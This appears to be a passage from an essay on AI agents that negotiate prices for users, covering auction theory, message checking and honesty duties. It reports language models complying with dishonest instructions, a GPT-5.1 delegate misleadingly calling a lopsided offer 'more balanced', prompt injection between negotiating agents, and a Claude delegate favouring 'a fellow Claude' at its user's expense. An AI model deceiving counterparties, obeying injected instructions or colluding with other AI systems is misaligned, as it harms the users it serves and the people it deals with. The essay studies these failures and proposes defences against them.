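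Dishonesty is a different problem, because it can benefit the user. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating, such as reporting die rolls. People asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to specify exactly what it should report. They didn't always request more cheating from machines than from human helpers, but language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

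"Get me the best price" is also a general goal, and a model may pursue it by misleading the other side without being asked to. Erdogan and colleagues describe an exchange in which GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share of the gain from 27% to 93%. The other delegate objected and they reached a fairer agreement, but a weaker delegate might have believed the claim.

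### Rules, checks and secrets

Strategy-proof rules protect honest users in some auctions and school assignments, but honest users are harder to protect in a private sale. Suppose the delegates report their users' limits to a program that sets the price halfway between the two. If the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, honest reports give a price of 80. If the buyer's delegate reports 70 instead, the price falls to 65. If the seller's delegate also misreports, giving 90, there is no deal.

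If an outsider fixes the price in advance and each delegate can only accept or refuse it, neither gains by misrepresenting its limit. But if that price is 80, a seller with a minimum of 60 and a buyer with a maximum of 75 would miss a deal with a combined gain of 15.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when limits are private and neither side can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, no rule can complete every worthwhile trade, make honesty each side's best strategy, leave nobody worse off for taking part and work without outside money all at once. Designers of markets for delegates therefore have to choose which of these four properties to give up. Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest delegates missed some deals.

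Checking messages is more straightforward. The A2A standard lets agents from different companies communicate, and MCP connects agents to tools and data. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* points out that neither standard ensures a sensible or fair outcome. It proposes software that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. With a structured protocol, both tested models reached agreement in every trial, compared with about 97% and 93% in free conversation. Each condition had 30 trials, so the difference is only one or two negotiations, and the main benefit of checking may be less variable outcomes. An attempt to extend the system to divisions among three parties mostly failed.

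Ordinary software could prevent nearly all overspending by refusing any price above the user's limit. This check should run on the user's side, since a shared program could also leak the limit. But it can't detect a bad deal within the limit or stop every attempt to manipulate a delegate through the messages it receives. Walsh reports that prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains hidden instructions for the other, can be highly effective in these negotiations.

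Keeping limits secret also has drawbacks. A marketplace could disclose only rankings, which worked better in the double auctions but worse in exchanges of many goods. Users could tell their delegates a lower limit than their real one, which protects against leaks and early settlement. But if a buyer's real limit is 100 and the delegate is told 85, it will turn down the desk at 90, although the buyer would have gained 10.

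Private information can also go to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues gave both sides' exact values to a mediator that looked for the largest total gain, and the results were close to the maximum. But the researchers supplied the true values, whereas delegates in a real market would have to report them and could gain by lying to the mediator, just as they could by lying to each other.

### Loyalty to the user and fairness to the other side

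A delegate can also be too kind to the other side, for instance if it favours models like itself. In an experiment described earlier, Gemini models cooperated more or less depending on how similar to them the prompt said the other player was. Anthropic reports that one delegate offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, and the seller's delegate accepted because the balls were going to "a fellow Claude". If such favours were common, users on one side would get worse deals because of a loyalty they hadn't asked for.

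The Yale figures show no sign that models favour copies of themselves. A model's average results as buyer and seller can be used to predict how it would do against itself without favouritism. For o3 as a seller, the prediction is the share sellers usually get from o3 plus the amount by which o3 exceeds the average seller. That comes to 66.9%, and o3 took 67.7% when selling to itself. For DeepSeek-V3, the prediction is 51.6% and the result was 51.5%. But the models apparently didn't know whom they were facing, so this doesn't rule out favouritism when delegates identify themselves.

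It is harder to settle whether a delegate should deliberately be fair to the other side. One argument for fairness is that people with weaker delegates, perhaps because they can't afford better ones, lose money and may never find out. Another is that greedy delegates can harm their own users. In the double auctions, if buyers and sellers had each asked for about half of the gain, they would have completed most of the trades that full disclosure prevented.

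The opposing view is that people use a delegate to get a good price, and the other side has its own delegate to protect its interests. A generous delegate may transfer money from a household to a large retailer.

An equal split of the gain is also a poor general duty because the delegate doesn't know how large the gain is. If the desk's seller would accept 60 but claims a minimum of 90, a fair-minded delegate for a buyer with a limit of 100 will offer 95, halfway between the claimed minimum and the limit. The seller then takes 35 of the 40 in gain. A delegate that is known to split the difference therefore rewards the other side for lying.

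A duty not to lie avoids this weakness, because a delegate can keep it without knowing the other side's limit. The buyer's delegate can refuse to reveal the 100 without claiming that 70 is the most its user can pay. This duty is stricter than the law, which often tolerates some bluffing about price limits. It would put honest delegates at a disadvantage against bluffing ones, so it works best as a rule for a whole marketplace. Such a rule would be easier to enforce for models than for people, because a delegate's real limit is usually written in its instructions rather than kept in someone's head, and an auditor can compare it with what the delegate told the other side.

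As long as the model bargains honestly, the user is the best person to decide how generous it should be. One participant in Anthropic's marketplace wanted colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler", while another told his delegate to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". A delegate that always pushed for the best possible price would have served only the second participant well.
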